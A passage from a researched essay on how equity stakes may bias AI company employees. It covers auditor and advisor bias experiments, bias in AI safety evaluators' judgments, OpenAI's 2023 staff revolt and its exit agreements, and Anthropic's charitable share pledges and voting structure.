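Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker review experiments in which it reduced bias when advisors had reputations to protect, when clients could punish bad advice, or when professional norms put the client first. They object that lies could be detected in these experiments, either by the participants or because of the experimenters' rules, while in medicine it is much harder to establish that an advisor has lied. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection also applies to AI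 evaluation, where a wrong judgment may look reasonable. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations, and concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse.

Nearly everyone at Anthropic holds equity, so disclosing it would tell colleagues little they didn't know. Readers of a published risk report might learn something from the disclosure, but they would have to guess how much to discount the findings.

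### Sharing the reward

*Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of a shared reward on 95 professional internal auditors at two conferences in Germany. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten errors in a list of 30 sums. The auditors then received the answer key and another participant's sheet, and reported that person's score.

These reports determined pay for 50 of the auditors. When each person's pay depended only on their own score, reports were accurate on average. When partners shared the reward, each earning €1 for every point either of them scored, the auditors overstated their partner's score by 16% on average. When partners competed, they understated it by 22%. Most auditors reported the true score under every pay scheme, including 70% under shared pay and 86% under individual pay. The auditors had the answers in front of them,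 so the misreporting was probably deliberate in most cases. Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2020) report in the published version that they replicated the results with students.

In an earlier experiment that Balafoutas and colleagues review, people paired in teams lied more about the roll of a die, even though each kept only half of the gain from a lie. Free-riding would predict less lying. People may feel less responsible when a colleague also reports, or may see the lie as a favour to their partner. Two people splitting a few euros are in a very different situation from 5,300 people with a stake in the same share price, but a small team that tests one model might feel the same loyalty.

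The review also covers Omar and Stewart (2015), who found that internal auditors became less objective when their pay depended on the company's performance, as pay in shares does. They found no such effect when pay depended on the auditor's own performance.

### An ambiguous safety test

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 AI companies that had published safety frameworks, policies meant to keep the risks of their models acceptable, by May 2025. Suppose one framework requires extra safeguards if a model gives novices significant help with dangerous biology, and that in a trial, 31% of novices with the model complete a laboratory task, compared with 24% without it. An evaluator has to decide whether the difference is real, whether the novices used the model well, and whether seven percentage points count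 as significant help.

Mayraz found the most bias under this kind of uncertainty, and a small bias can change the decision. Suppose an evaluator estimates risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 50. If the true value is 52 and unbiased estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10, an unbiased evaluator would correctly conclude 58% of the time that the model crosses the threshold. The gap between Mayraz's farmers and bakers was nearly 4% of the scale. If each group moved by half of that, the bias was about two points, and a two-point shift towards judging the model safe would lower the evaluator's 58% to 50%. If the true value were 80, the same bias would hardly matter, because the evaluator would still be right more than 99% of the time.

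Review by colleagues with the same bias wouldn't fix this, because adding reviewers averages out their random errors but not an error they all share. Three independent unbiased evaluators deciding by majority would be right 62% of the time, but three with the two-point bias would still be right only 50% of the time.

The evaluator's task also resembles the auditors' when a product team says the model is below the threshold and asks the evaluator to agree. Moore and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether auditors worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's, so asking evaluators to write down their view first may not be enough.

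Age and years of experience made no difference among those auditors, so expertise might not help. Unlike the participants, AI evaluators can often run another test, and Mayraz notes that better information should reduce bias by reducing uncertainty. The benefit would be smaller if evaluators asked for more tests only when they disliked the first result.

Outsiders may also review the decision. Homewood and colleagues argue that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with management, although some may censor themselves. But the reviews Homewood and colleagues propose check whether a company followed its framework, so a reviewer could confirm that the evaluator took every required step and still not question the evaluator's final judgment.

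The experiments involved much smaller sums than employees may have at stake, so they can't be used to predict the size of the employees' bias. If Mayraz's gap grew in proportion to the money, a stake of about £320 in the price would put farmers and bakers at opposite ends of the scale, so the gap couldn't keep growing at that rate up to $10 million. Someone with millions at stake has more reason to hope for a safe result, but may also be more aware of the conflict and try to correct for it, and would lose more if the model caused an accident.

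Evaluators may also have a loyalty that counteracts their financial interest. Moore and colleagues found that buyers' agents were biased too, in the buyer's favour. An evaluator whose job is to find dangers, on a team that takes pride in finding them, might be inclined to see danger despite owning shares. None of these experiments set a financial interest against a professional role, so they can't show which would have the stronger effect.

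### Testing AI evaluators

A better experiment would use working AI evaluators and realistic test files, some clear and some close to a threshold, that a panel with no financial interest had already judged. The experimenters would randomly assign some evaluators a bonus of, say, $2,000 if the model in the file was later released, and the others a fixed payment equal to the bonus's expected value. They would also randomly assign each evaluator to work with a product team or a safety team. Each evaluator would make a recommendation to the team, then give a private estimate that would earn a large payment if it matched the panel's judgment.

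If the bonus changed only the recommendations, evaluators would be knowingly slanting their reports, and protection from retaliation might help. If it also changed their private estimates, the company would need a judge with no financial interest. If the team had a large effect and the bonus a small one, which team evaluators belong to would matter more than how the company pays them. Telling some evaluators about the bonus only after they had read the file would show whether it affected how they read the evidence, as a stake in the outcome seems to have done in the simulated lawsuit.

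A study would need roughly 450 decisions in each group to detect a difference as large as the one among the auditors (29% against 21%). Fifty evaluators per group judging ten files each would be about enough if every decision were independent, but more would be needed if some evaluators were consistently stricter than others. No ordinary research budget could pay bonuses as large as the evaluators' real stakes. An AI company could get closer to testing the effect of those stakes by having outside evaluators who own no shares re-mark its old test files without seeing the original verdicts, then checking whether its own staff had been more lenient on the close calls.

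## The staff revolt and the exit agreements at OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

Two episodes at OpenAI involved far more money than any experiment could offer. In November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. Many of them were waiting to sell shares at the time. Six months later, Vox revealed that departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned.

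### Five days in November

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business in 2023, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time explains. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in response.

The dismissal came in the last stages of a tender offer. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to HRKatha, this was about three times the company's valuation in April. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported on Saturday, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, that the sale was in doubt. According to an extract from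 the article in The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price.

On Monday an open letter began to circulate in which staff threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports around 500 signatures at first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. Microsoft was setting up a new AI subsidiary for Altman to run, and the letter said Microsoft had promised jobs there to all OpenAI employees, as SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports.

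Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Altman got the job back late on Tuesday. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, reported that the share sale was back on track almost at once, at the same valuation. OpenAI gave staff an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell, and Gulf News later reported that the company had completed the deal at an $86 billion valuation. Employees who wanted to sell therefore got the price they had expected before the crisis, a few weeks later than planned.

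### What the money can explain

Suppose an employee had $3 million of vested units at the tender price and planned to sell $1 million of them. If the dismissal had only stopped the sale, the employee would have kept all the units but had to wait for the $1 million in cash. If OpenAI's value had fallen back to the $28 billion of April, the units would have been worth about $980,000, a loss of about $2 million. If the company had collapsed, the employee would have lost all $3 million.

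Staff stood to lose far more if the company collapsed than if the tender offer was cancelled, though the press focused mostly on the offer. The offer was worth $1 billion, a little over 1% of the company's value.

So employees had a strong financial motive to want Altman back, but it's much harder to tell whether that motive is why they signed. Because 97% of staff signed, there are very few non-signers to compare them with, which makes it hard to check whether people with large vested holdings were more likely to sign than people with small ones. The signers must have included recent hires who had vested nothing, but their signatures don't rule out a financial motive either, because they had unvested units.

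The order in which people signed might be more informative. Once 500 names were on the letter, the board already faced losing most of its staff, and each of the next 240 or so signatures added little pressure. Someone who cared only about the value of their units could have left signing to others. Yet signing also carried little risk by then, since the board could hardly dismiss 500 people, so even a weak financial motive might have been enough. Wanting to avoid being among the last holdouts, or to be sure of a job at Microsoft, would explain the late signatures at least as well. A list of when each person signed and what they owned could help separate these motives.

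It is also unclear how many signers would have left if the board had not given way. Employees who moved to Microsoft would have given up their unvested units, and their vested units would have been claims on a company with hardly any staff. The letter mentioned positions at Microsoft but did not mention any replacement for the lost equity. A signer who cared only about money would therefore have had reason to threaten to leave but not to do it, while one who was loyal to Altman might have meant it.

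### Fear of collapse, loyalty and the board's silence

Several people involved later explained their actions under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. Musk accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

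Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the directors behind Altman's dismissal, but within three days he had signed the staff letter demanding its reversal. He had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and had written a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying". He told the court that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

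Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos". She still wanted him to stay and feared that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team that prepared for the risks of more advanced AI, told the jury that she had signed the letter supporting Altman because she expected staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise. She thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

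In all these accounts, fear of a collapse mattered more than enthusiasm for Altman. But the witnesses gave them two and a half years after the event, and few would tell a jury that they had signed for the money. "Saving the company" could also include protecting the mission, their colleagues and their own units. Campbell's account is perhaps the most believable, because Musk's lawyers called her as a witness against OpenAI and she had little reason to make the company look good.

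Loyalty is just as hard to separate from money, because an employee may feel grateful to a chief executive partly for making them rich. Bloomberg reported that Altman testified he had given equity to early staff. Musk's lawyers evidently thought equity could affect what a witness said. When Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified for the company, they had him confirm that he had a stake of more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

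The board explained little about why it dismissed Altman, which made the staff's decision easier. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause but followed a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Employees heard almost none of this at the time. They may have heard a good deal from Altman's side. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to tell them about an "evil coup".

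The directors' reported comments to executives probably made things worse. In their letter, employees alleged that the board had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, according to an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). That view might be defensible for a nonprofit board that believed the company had become dangerous. But anyone with money in OpenAI would have heard a threat to their savings, and those who had joined for the mission would have wondered how destroying the company could serve it.

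Bénabou's theory of groupthink predicts that people whose wealth depends on a joint project will avoid bad news about it. Some of the signers may have been glad not to know what Altman had done. The theory doesn't fit Murati well, however, because she pressed the board for its reasons and didn't get a satisfactory answer.

The board didn't give staff a safety concern to weigh against their money, although Fortune (2023) noted that press reports citing anonymous sources described a disagreement over how quickly to sell AI products. The revolt would be much better evidence about equity and safety if the board had told staff that a particular model was dangerous or that Altman had skipped a safety check. At the trial, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If employees had known of that allegation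 in November 2023 and signed anyway, they would have been accepting a known safety problem.

The episode is stronger evidence about power. The nonprofit structure was meant to let directors with no duty to shareholders overrule the people who stood to profit, and it failed the first time they tried. Microsoft and the venture capital investors also pushed for the reversal, so employees may not have been able to force it alone. But the staff had a threat that the investors lacked, since OpenAI could not have operated without its employees. The earlier calculations suggested that a joint threat to resign would be the cheapest and most effective way for employees to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's staff showed how well such a threat can work, but they used it against the board, which was supposed to put safety ahead of profit.

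OpenAI's employees have since used their collective influence to win another internal dispute, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026), whose account is based on staff messages on the company's Slack. Employees' financial interest in such disputes has also grown, because OpenAI's valuation in 2025 was nearly six times as high as in the 2023 sale.

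### What leavers had to sign

The 747 signers had safety in numbers. People who left OpenAI one at a time did not, and until May 2024 the company's paperwork put a price on anything critical they might say afterwards. It worked like this:

1. When employees joined, they signed equity papers that required anyone leaving to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release usually means giving up legal claims against the other party, and new staff seem to have given the line little thought.
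2. When they left, they received the release itself. It included a promise, with no end date, not to criticise OpenAI, and it forbade them to reveal that they had made such a promise.
3. OpenAI pressed them to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the equity papers allowed 60. One person asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days.
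4. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested units. In return for the promise of silence, the company offered only to let them keep what they already owned.
5. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that people who didn't sign would be "not eligible to participate in future tender events".

The second threat was nearly as serious as the first, because staff had no other way to sell their units. OpenAI could have carried it out and still truthfully said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

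The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and decide who could sell in a tender offer. These powers worked only against individuals. They existed by April 2023, the date of the documents, but were of no use to the board during the November revolt because cancelling the equity of nearly the whole workforce would have destroyed the company.

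The exit agreements probably also made the revolt look more unanimous than it was. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the equity provision dated back to 2019. Any former employees who had signed the release and agreed with the board about Altman therefore couldn't have supported it publicly in November 2023 without risking their equity. No one knows how many people were in this position, because the agreements also forbade them to say they were bound.

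### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in spring 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the release. He later said that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, he expected to be left with at most about $300,000.

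Even if Kokotajlo had thought there was only a 50% chance that OpenAI would follow through, his expected loss would have been $850,000, compared with the roughly $253,000 that the employee in the earlier example expected to lose by raising a concern. He was also risking future gains, since the same units would have been worth nearly $10 million, before dilution, at the $500 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in 2025.

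Vox found that most former employees in his position gave in to the pressure and signed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote after the story broke that he had signed only to keep his vested equity. His account is better evidence of the forfeiture channel than the studies of accounting fraud, which couldn't observe employees' motives.

The agreements made former employees' silence uninformative. Before May 2024, an outsider might reasonably have taken it as a good sign that few of them criticised OpenAI on safety. Some signers had no complaints, and others would have kept quiet anyway, out of loyalty or because they wanted to work with the company again. Leavers also remained bound by ordinary confidentiality rules, which still prevented Kokotajlo from disclosing some of what he knew.

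### How OpenAI backed down

Piper (2024) revealed the exit agreements on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Altman apologised publicly the next day. He wrote that he hadn't known about the provision for clawing back vested equity, and that OpenAI had never used it and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign.

Four days later Vox published many of the documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers that gave the company its powers over equity. Kwon, who had told staff that the team noticed the problem only about a month before, had signed a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day rule. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, since executives sign many long documents. It is harder to believe that nobody in charge knew about a threat the company was making to departing staff in plain language. An employment lawyer told Vox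 that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

After Altman's apology, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the promises they had already made, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Gizmodo cited a Bloomberg report that the company was releasing most of its past employees from their promises.

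OpenAI says it never carried out the threat to cancel equity, and Kokotajlo kept his units. But the threat could work without being carried out. People who signed the exit agreement kept their equity, so the company had no reason to cancel it, and no outsider could see that anything had happened.

OpenAI's promises at first didn't cover tender offers. Asked whether it would bar critics from selling, the company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. This answer covered people who had joined competitors, but it didn't rule out excluding critics. In June 2024 OpenAI reportedly changed its rules so that current and former staff could take part in sales on equal terms. This resolved most of the problem, although OpenAI still decides when sales take place.

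### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the signers objected to OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first.

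The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

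The first commitment would remove the threat that OpenAI had used on leavers, but it wouldn't protect the unvested equity of current employees who lost their jobs. This may partly explain why all four current OpenAI employees who signed the June letter did so anonymously, whereas hundreds of their colleagues had signed the November letter under their own names. Far more people may also have agreed with the November letter, and it demanded the return of a popular boss, while the June letter criticised the company's leadership. Still, the contrast fits the forfeiture channel well, as does Hilton's conduct. He kept quiet while his equity depended on it and signed the June letter within weeks of the agreements becoming public.

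In July, news broke that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations of securities law. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards, which can be 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in a successful case. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's staff faced a penalty for speaking and had also signed away the reward. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards were associated with many more employees exposing fraud. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

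The complaint could cover only some safety concerns, because an employee who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous may have no securities violation to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) later recommended clear whistleblower protections for the industry.

Former staff have since opposed OpenAI much more openly. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell, filed a brief against the company in Musk's lawsuit. Another of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Under the old exit terms, OpenAI could have threatened to cancel that equity because he criticized the company. By 2025 his main financial risk was that his shares would lose value if the lawsuit succeeded.

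## Charitable pledges and employee votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's equity terms are very different from those OpenAI once used to keep departing employees quiet. Anthropic employees can pledge some of their shares to charity, and the company adds more shares to the gift. Employees who pledge also reportedly get votes on a few questions about how the company is run. An employee with a large stake may therefore consider the charities' money as well as their own, and may have some power without threatening to resign.

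### How the match works

The terms of Anthropic's donation match depend on when it made the job offer. Employees with offer letters from before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their equity, and the company gives three shares for each one they donate. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* explains that the match applies to vested shares and that the company contributes non-voting shares. About half of the staff take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

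An early employee with 100,000 vested shares has $8.3 million in stock at the offer price of $83. If the employee pledges 50,000 shares, they keep 50,000, worth $4.15 million. Anthropic adds 150,000 shares, so the charity gets 200,000, worth $16.6 million. A later hire with the same holding could pledge 25,000 shares and keep 75,000. Anthropic would add 25,000, so the charity would get 50,000, worth $4.15 million.

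Anthropic employees donated shares in August 2026, and the company recorded a $2 billion expense for matching them. It paid the match in October with about 28 million shares, so employees must have donated between about 9 million shares, if all the gifts earned the three-to-one match, and 28 million, if none did.

Anthropic has reserved over 550 million shares to match charitable pledges that staff made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion. Those figures seem to assume a share price of about $95. At the offer price, the pledges would be worth roughly $20 billion and the company's match $46 billion, so staff have pledged about 9% of the value of their options and RSUs.

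The founders have gone further and pledged 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. Each founder would keep about $4 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Does a pledge remove the conflict of interest?

The value of a pledged share still depends on how the company does. If the share price drops 2%, the early employee who pledged half loses $83,000 on the shares they kept, instead of the $166,000 they would have lost without a pledge. But the charity's 200,000 shares lose $332,000 in value. Whether the employee now has less reason to want a high share price depends on how much they care about the charity's money.

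Let w be the value the employee puts on a dollar for the charity, compared with a dollar for themselves. Then the number of shares they effectively have at stake is

kept shares + w × shares going to the charity

For someone who starts with 100,000 shares and pledges the maximum, this gives:

| Value of a charity's dollar to the holder | Early employee | Later hire |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 | 75,000 |
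| 25 cents | 100,000 | 87,500 |
| 50 cents | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| $1 | 250,000 | 125,000 |

Pledging gives the early employee more at stake in the share price if they value the charity's dollar at more than 25 cents. For the later hire, the threshold is 50 cents. The pledge becomes worth making at the same thresholds, because giving up $1 to send $4 to a charity makes sense only for someone who values the charity's dollar at 25 cents or more. So anyone who pledges because they think the gift is worth its cost has at least as much reason as before to care about the share price.

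There are exceptions. Tax relief lowers the cost of giving, and some people may pledge to fit in with colleagues or to get votes. Those people could end up with less at stake.

A pledge can also raise the cost of losing one's job. The employee in the earlier example had $5 million of unvested equity and a 5% chance of being dismissed for speaking up. Suppose they joined early enough to get the three-to-one match and planned to give away half of that equity. Dismissal would then cost them $2.5 million and their charity $10 million. If they value a dollar for the charity as much as a dollar for themselves, the expected loss from speaking up rises from $250,000 to $625,000.

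Pledging may also make employees more willing to take risks. A large stake can make its owner cautious, because their first few million dollars matter far more to them than the next few. But a charity that hands out malaria nets can probably use its tenth million about as well as its first, so a donor has less reason to be careful with pledged shares. This effect is weaker if everyone gives to the same few causes at once, since those causes may run out of good ways to spend the money. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

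Anthropic's new charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund, can gain far more from some rises in the share price than it would lose from equal falls. The company has given the fund 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million. The fund can get a further 2% of the company each time its value rises by another 50% of the value at listing, starting at about $124.50 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* notes that these extra shares are at the board's discretion. If the price rose from $120 to $125, the fund's holding could grow by about $47 billion, whereas a fall from $120 to $115 would reduce it by about $4 billion. An employee who believes in the fund's work therefore has a reason to hope for a rise, even if they own no shares.

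This lasts only until the charity sells the shares. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Some gifts will then go into donor-advised funds, which could hold the shares for longer.

### An argument among employees

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from studying AI risks at a grant-making organisation to helping design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He worried that equity in Anthropic could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he still saw "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

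A reader asked in the comments why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone whose job includes judging Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that more training would be unsafe.

He agreed that the conflict was real. Equity holders who choose safety over sales will lose money, possibly a lot if that means dropping out of the race to build advanced AI. He thought this applied most to the company's leaders, who have the most equity and influence. Their judgment might be biased, or they might see clearly that what is best for them isn't best for the world. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually, because he could give some away and he also cared about security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now and to consider giving it up if his role or the situation changed.

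Another Anthropic employee thought equity had very little effect on their own decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They said they had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and couldn't remember thinking about their equity while doing so. They thought they were far more likely to be biased by their friends and colleagues, and by having a secure, prestigious job.

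Experiments on judgment give some support to both sides. In Moore and colleagues' study, even agents on flat pay favoured their own client, which fits the idea that belonging to a group can bias people without a financial incentive. But the buyers' agents greatly underestimated their own bias, so an employee who has never noticed their equity affecting an argument can't conclude much from that.

The employee also pointed out that their colleagues have pledged far more equity than any one person owns, much of it to similar causes. The employee therefore thought they would have almost as strong an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no equity.

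If that is right, refusing equity wouldn't do much for someone who cares about those causes. But caring about them also makes the conflict much larger than the employee's own stake suggests, so free-riding doesn't weaken the share-price incentive for altruistic employees as it does for selfish ones. At the offer price, the staff pledges, the company's match and the founders' pledges come to about $178 billion, so a 2% fall would cost the charities about $3.6 billion. In the earlier example, an ordinary employee who made a delay one percentage point more likely expected to lose $3,000 through the share price. If that employee cared about every pledged dollar as much as their own, the expected loss would be about $36 million.

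Altruists should also count the harm that a bad release could do to other people. In the earlier example, a release carried a 1% chance of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $50 billion. An altruist who believed those numbers would still ask for a delay that cost charities $3.6 billion. The expected damage equals the charities' loss when the chance of an accident is about 0.07%. Nobody can measure such a small chance with any confidence, and Mayraz found the most wishful thinking where people were most uncertain. An employee who wants to fund good causes could sincerely estimate the chance at 0.05% and support the release.

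The discussion also raised the possibility that equity makes a warning more convincing, because the person giving it will lose money if people act on it. This probably works better inside the company, where colleagues know that a delay could cost them all money. Outsiders often suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, so they may put more trust in someone who owns no shares.

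### When donors fund the watchdogs

Much of the staff's money may go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. TechCrunch drew this conclusion from interviews with employees and institutions, according to UA.News. Some organisations in this field test AI companies' models or argue for laws to restrain them, and these organisations could come to depend on the company they are supposed to watch.

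Suppose that a safety nonprofit gets $12 million of its $20 million annual budget from Anthropic staff. It is about to publish a critical report that would make a delay 10 percentage points more likely, and a delay would cut Anthropic's share price by 2%. The nonprofit's expected loss from the lower share price is 0.2% of $12 million, or $24,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the report leads these donors to withdraw half of their gifts, the expected loss from withdrawn gifts is $600,000. Like an ordinary employee, the nonprofit risks much more by annoying the people who pay it than by lowering the share price.

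Donors could have this effect without threatening anyone, by preferring groups whose work seems reasonable to them. People who work at Anthropic may seldom find it reasonable to say that Anthropic should stop, so a group that says so might never get a grant from them, let alone come to depend on their money.

If Anthropic's share price halved, the nonprofit would lose $6 million, or 30% of its budget. A serious accident with one of Anthropic's models could well cause such a fall, and the nonprofit would then lose the money just when people most needed independent safety research.

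But donors may be more varied than this suggests. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and some may want to fund strong outside criticism because they know how the company works. Governments and older foundations also fund AI safety. A charity can sell donated shares when it receives them, which protects it from a fall in their price but not from losing its donors.

One way to check would be to compare groups that call for binding limits on AI companies with groups whose tests the companies use in their voluntary policies. If the groups calling for limits grow more slowly as Anthropic money arrives, the worry looks more justified. Slower growth could have other causes, so it would help to know whether those groups have more success raising money from donors who own no AI shares.

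### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The classes separate voting rights from the right to share in the company's profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
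| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and the Public Benefit Fund | Generally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can normally decide, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* says some decisions need more than a simple majority. The share keeps its 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more Class A stock. A founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder who sold everything to remove their conflict of interest might therefore lose their part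 in controlling the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to stop Anthropic from putting profit ahead of its mission. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei. NDTV Profit explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. But a board normally can, and the trust can replace the directors who form its majority. OpenAI's directors tried to use a similar power in 2023, and the company's staff helped to defeat them.

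### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

Class E gives employees votes but no extra money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who went through the filing for his newsletter, says the votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares each employee has pledged to charity. An employee who pledges half of 500,000 shares would have about 50 times as many votes as a recent hire who pledges a quarter of 20,000. Employees who pledge no shares would have hardly any votes.

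Early staff probably have most of the votes. By TechCrunch's estimates, Anthropic will add about $2.30 for each dollar that employees pledge. For the match to average that much, about 65% of the pledged shares must come from people on the three-to-one match and the rest from people on the one-to-one match. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If former staff account for little of the pledged total, less than a fifth of the current workforce has roughly two-thirds of the votes.

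It is less clear what employees can vote on. NDTV Profit and Financial Express say Class E shares carry votes on limited matters, but neither lists those matters or gives the majority required. In September 2026, before the filing was public, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported that the employees' shares were meant to provide the deciding vote on certain questions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

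Winning an ordinary shareholder vote wouldn't be enough to overrule the trust. The founders already have 50.1% in those votes, but only the trust can elect or remove its own directors. Overruling it would probably require changing the rules that give it power. Such a change may need approval from Class E as well as the founders. If so, the staff could help the founders override the trust by approving the change, or protect the trust by refusing to approve it.

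Anthropic's old rules made it difficult to change the trust's powers. Under its 2024 charter, one way required 85% of the shareholder vote, and another required 75% of the votes of most preferred stock (the kind private-company investors usually hold). *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of that charter, adds that at least 75% of the board also had to agree. On today's board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three chosen by the trust, which could replace them before they voted.

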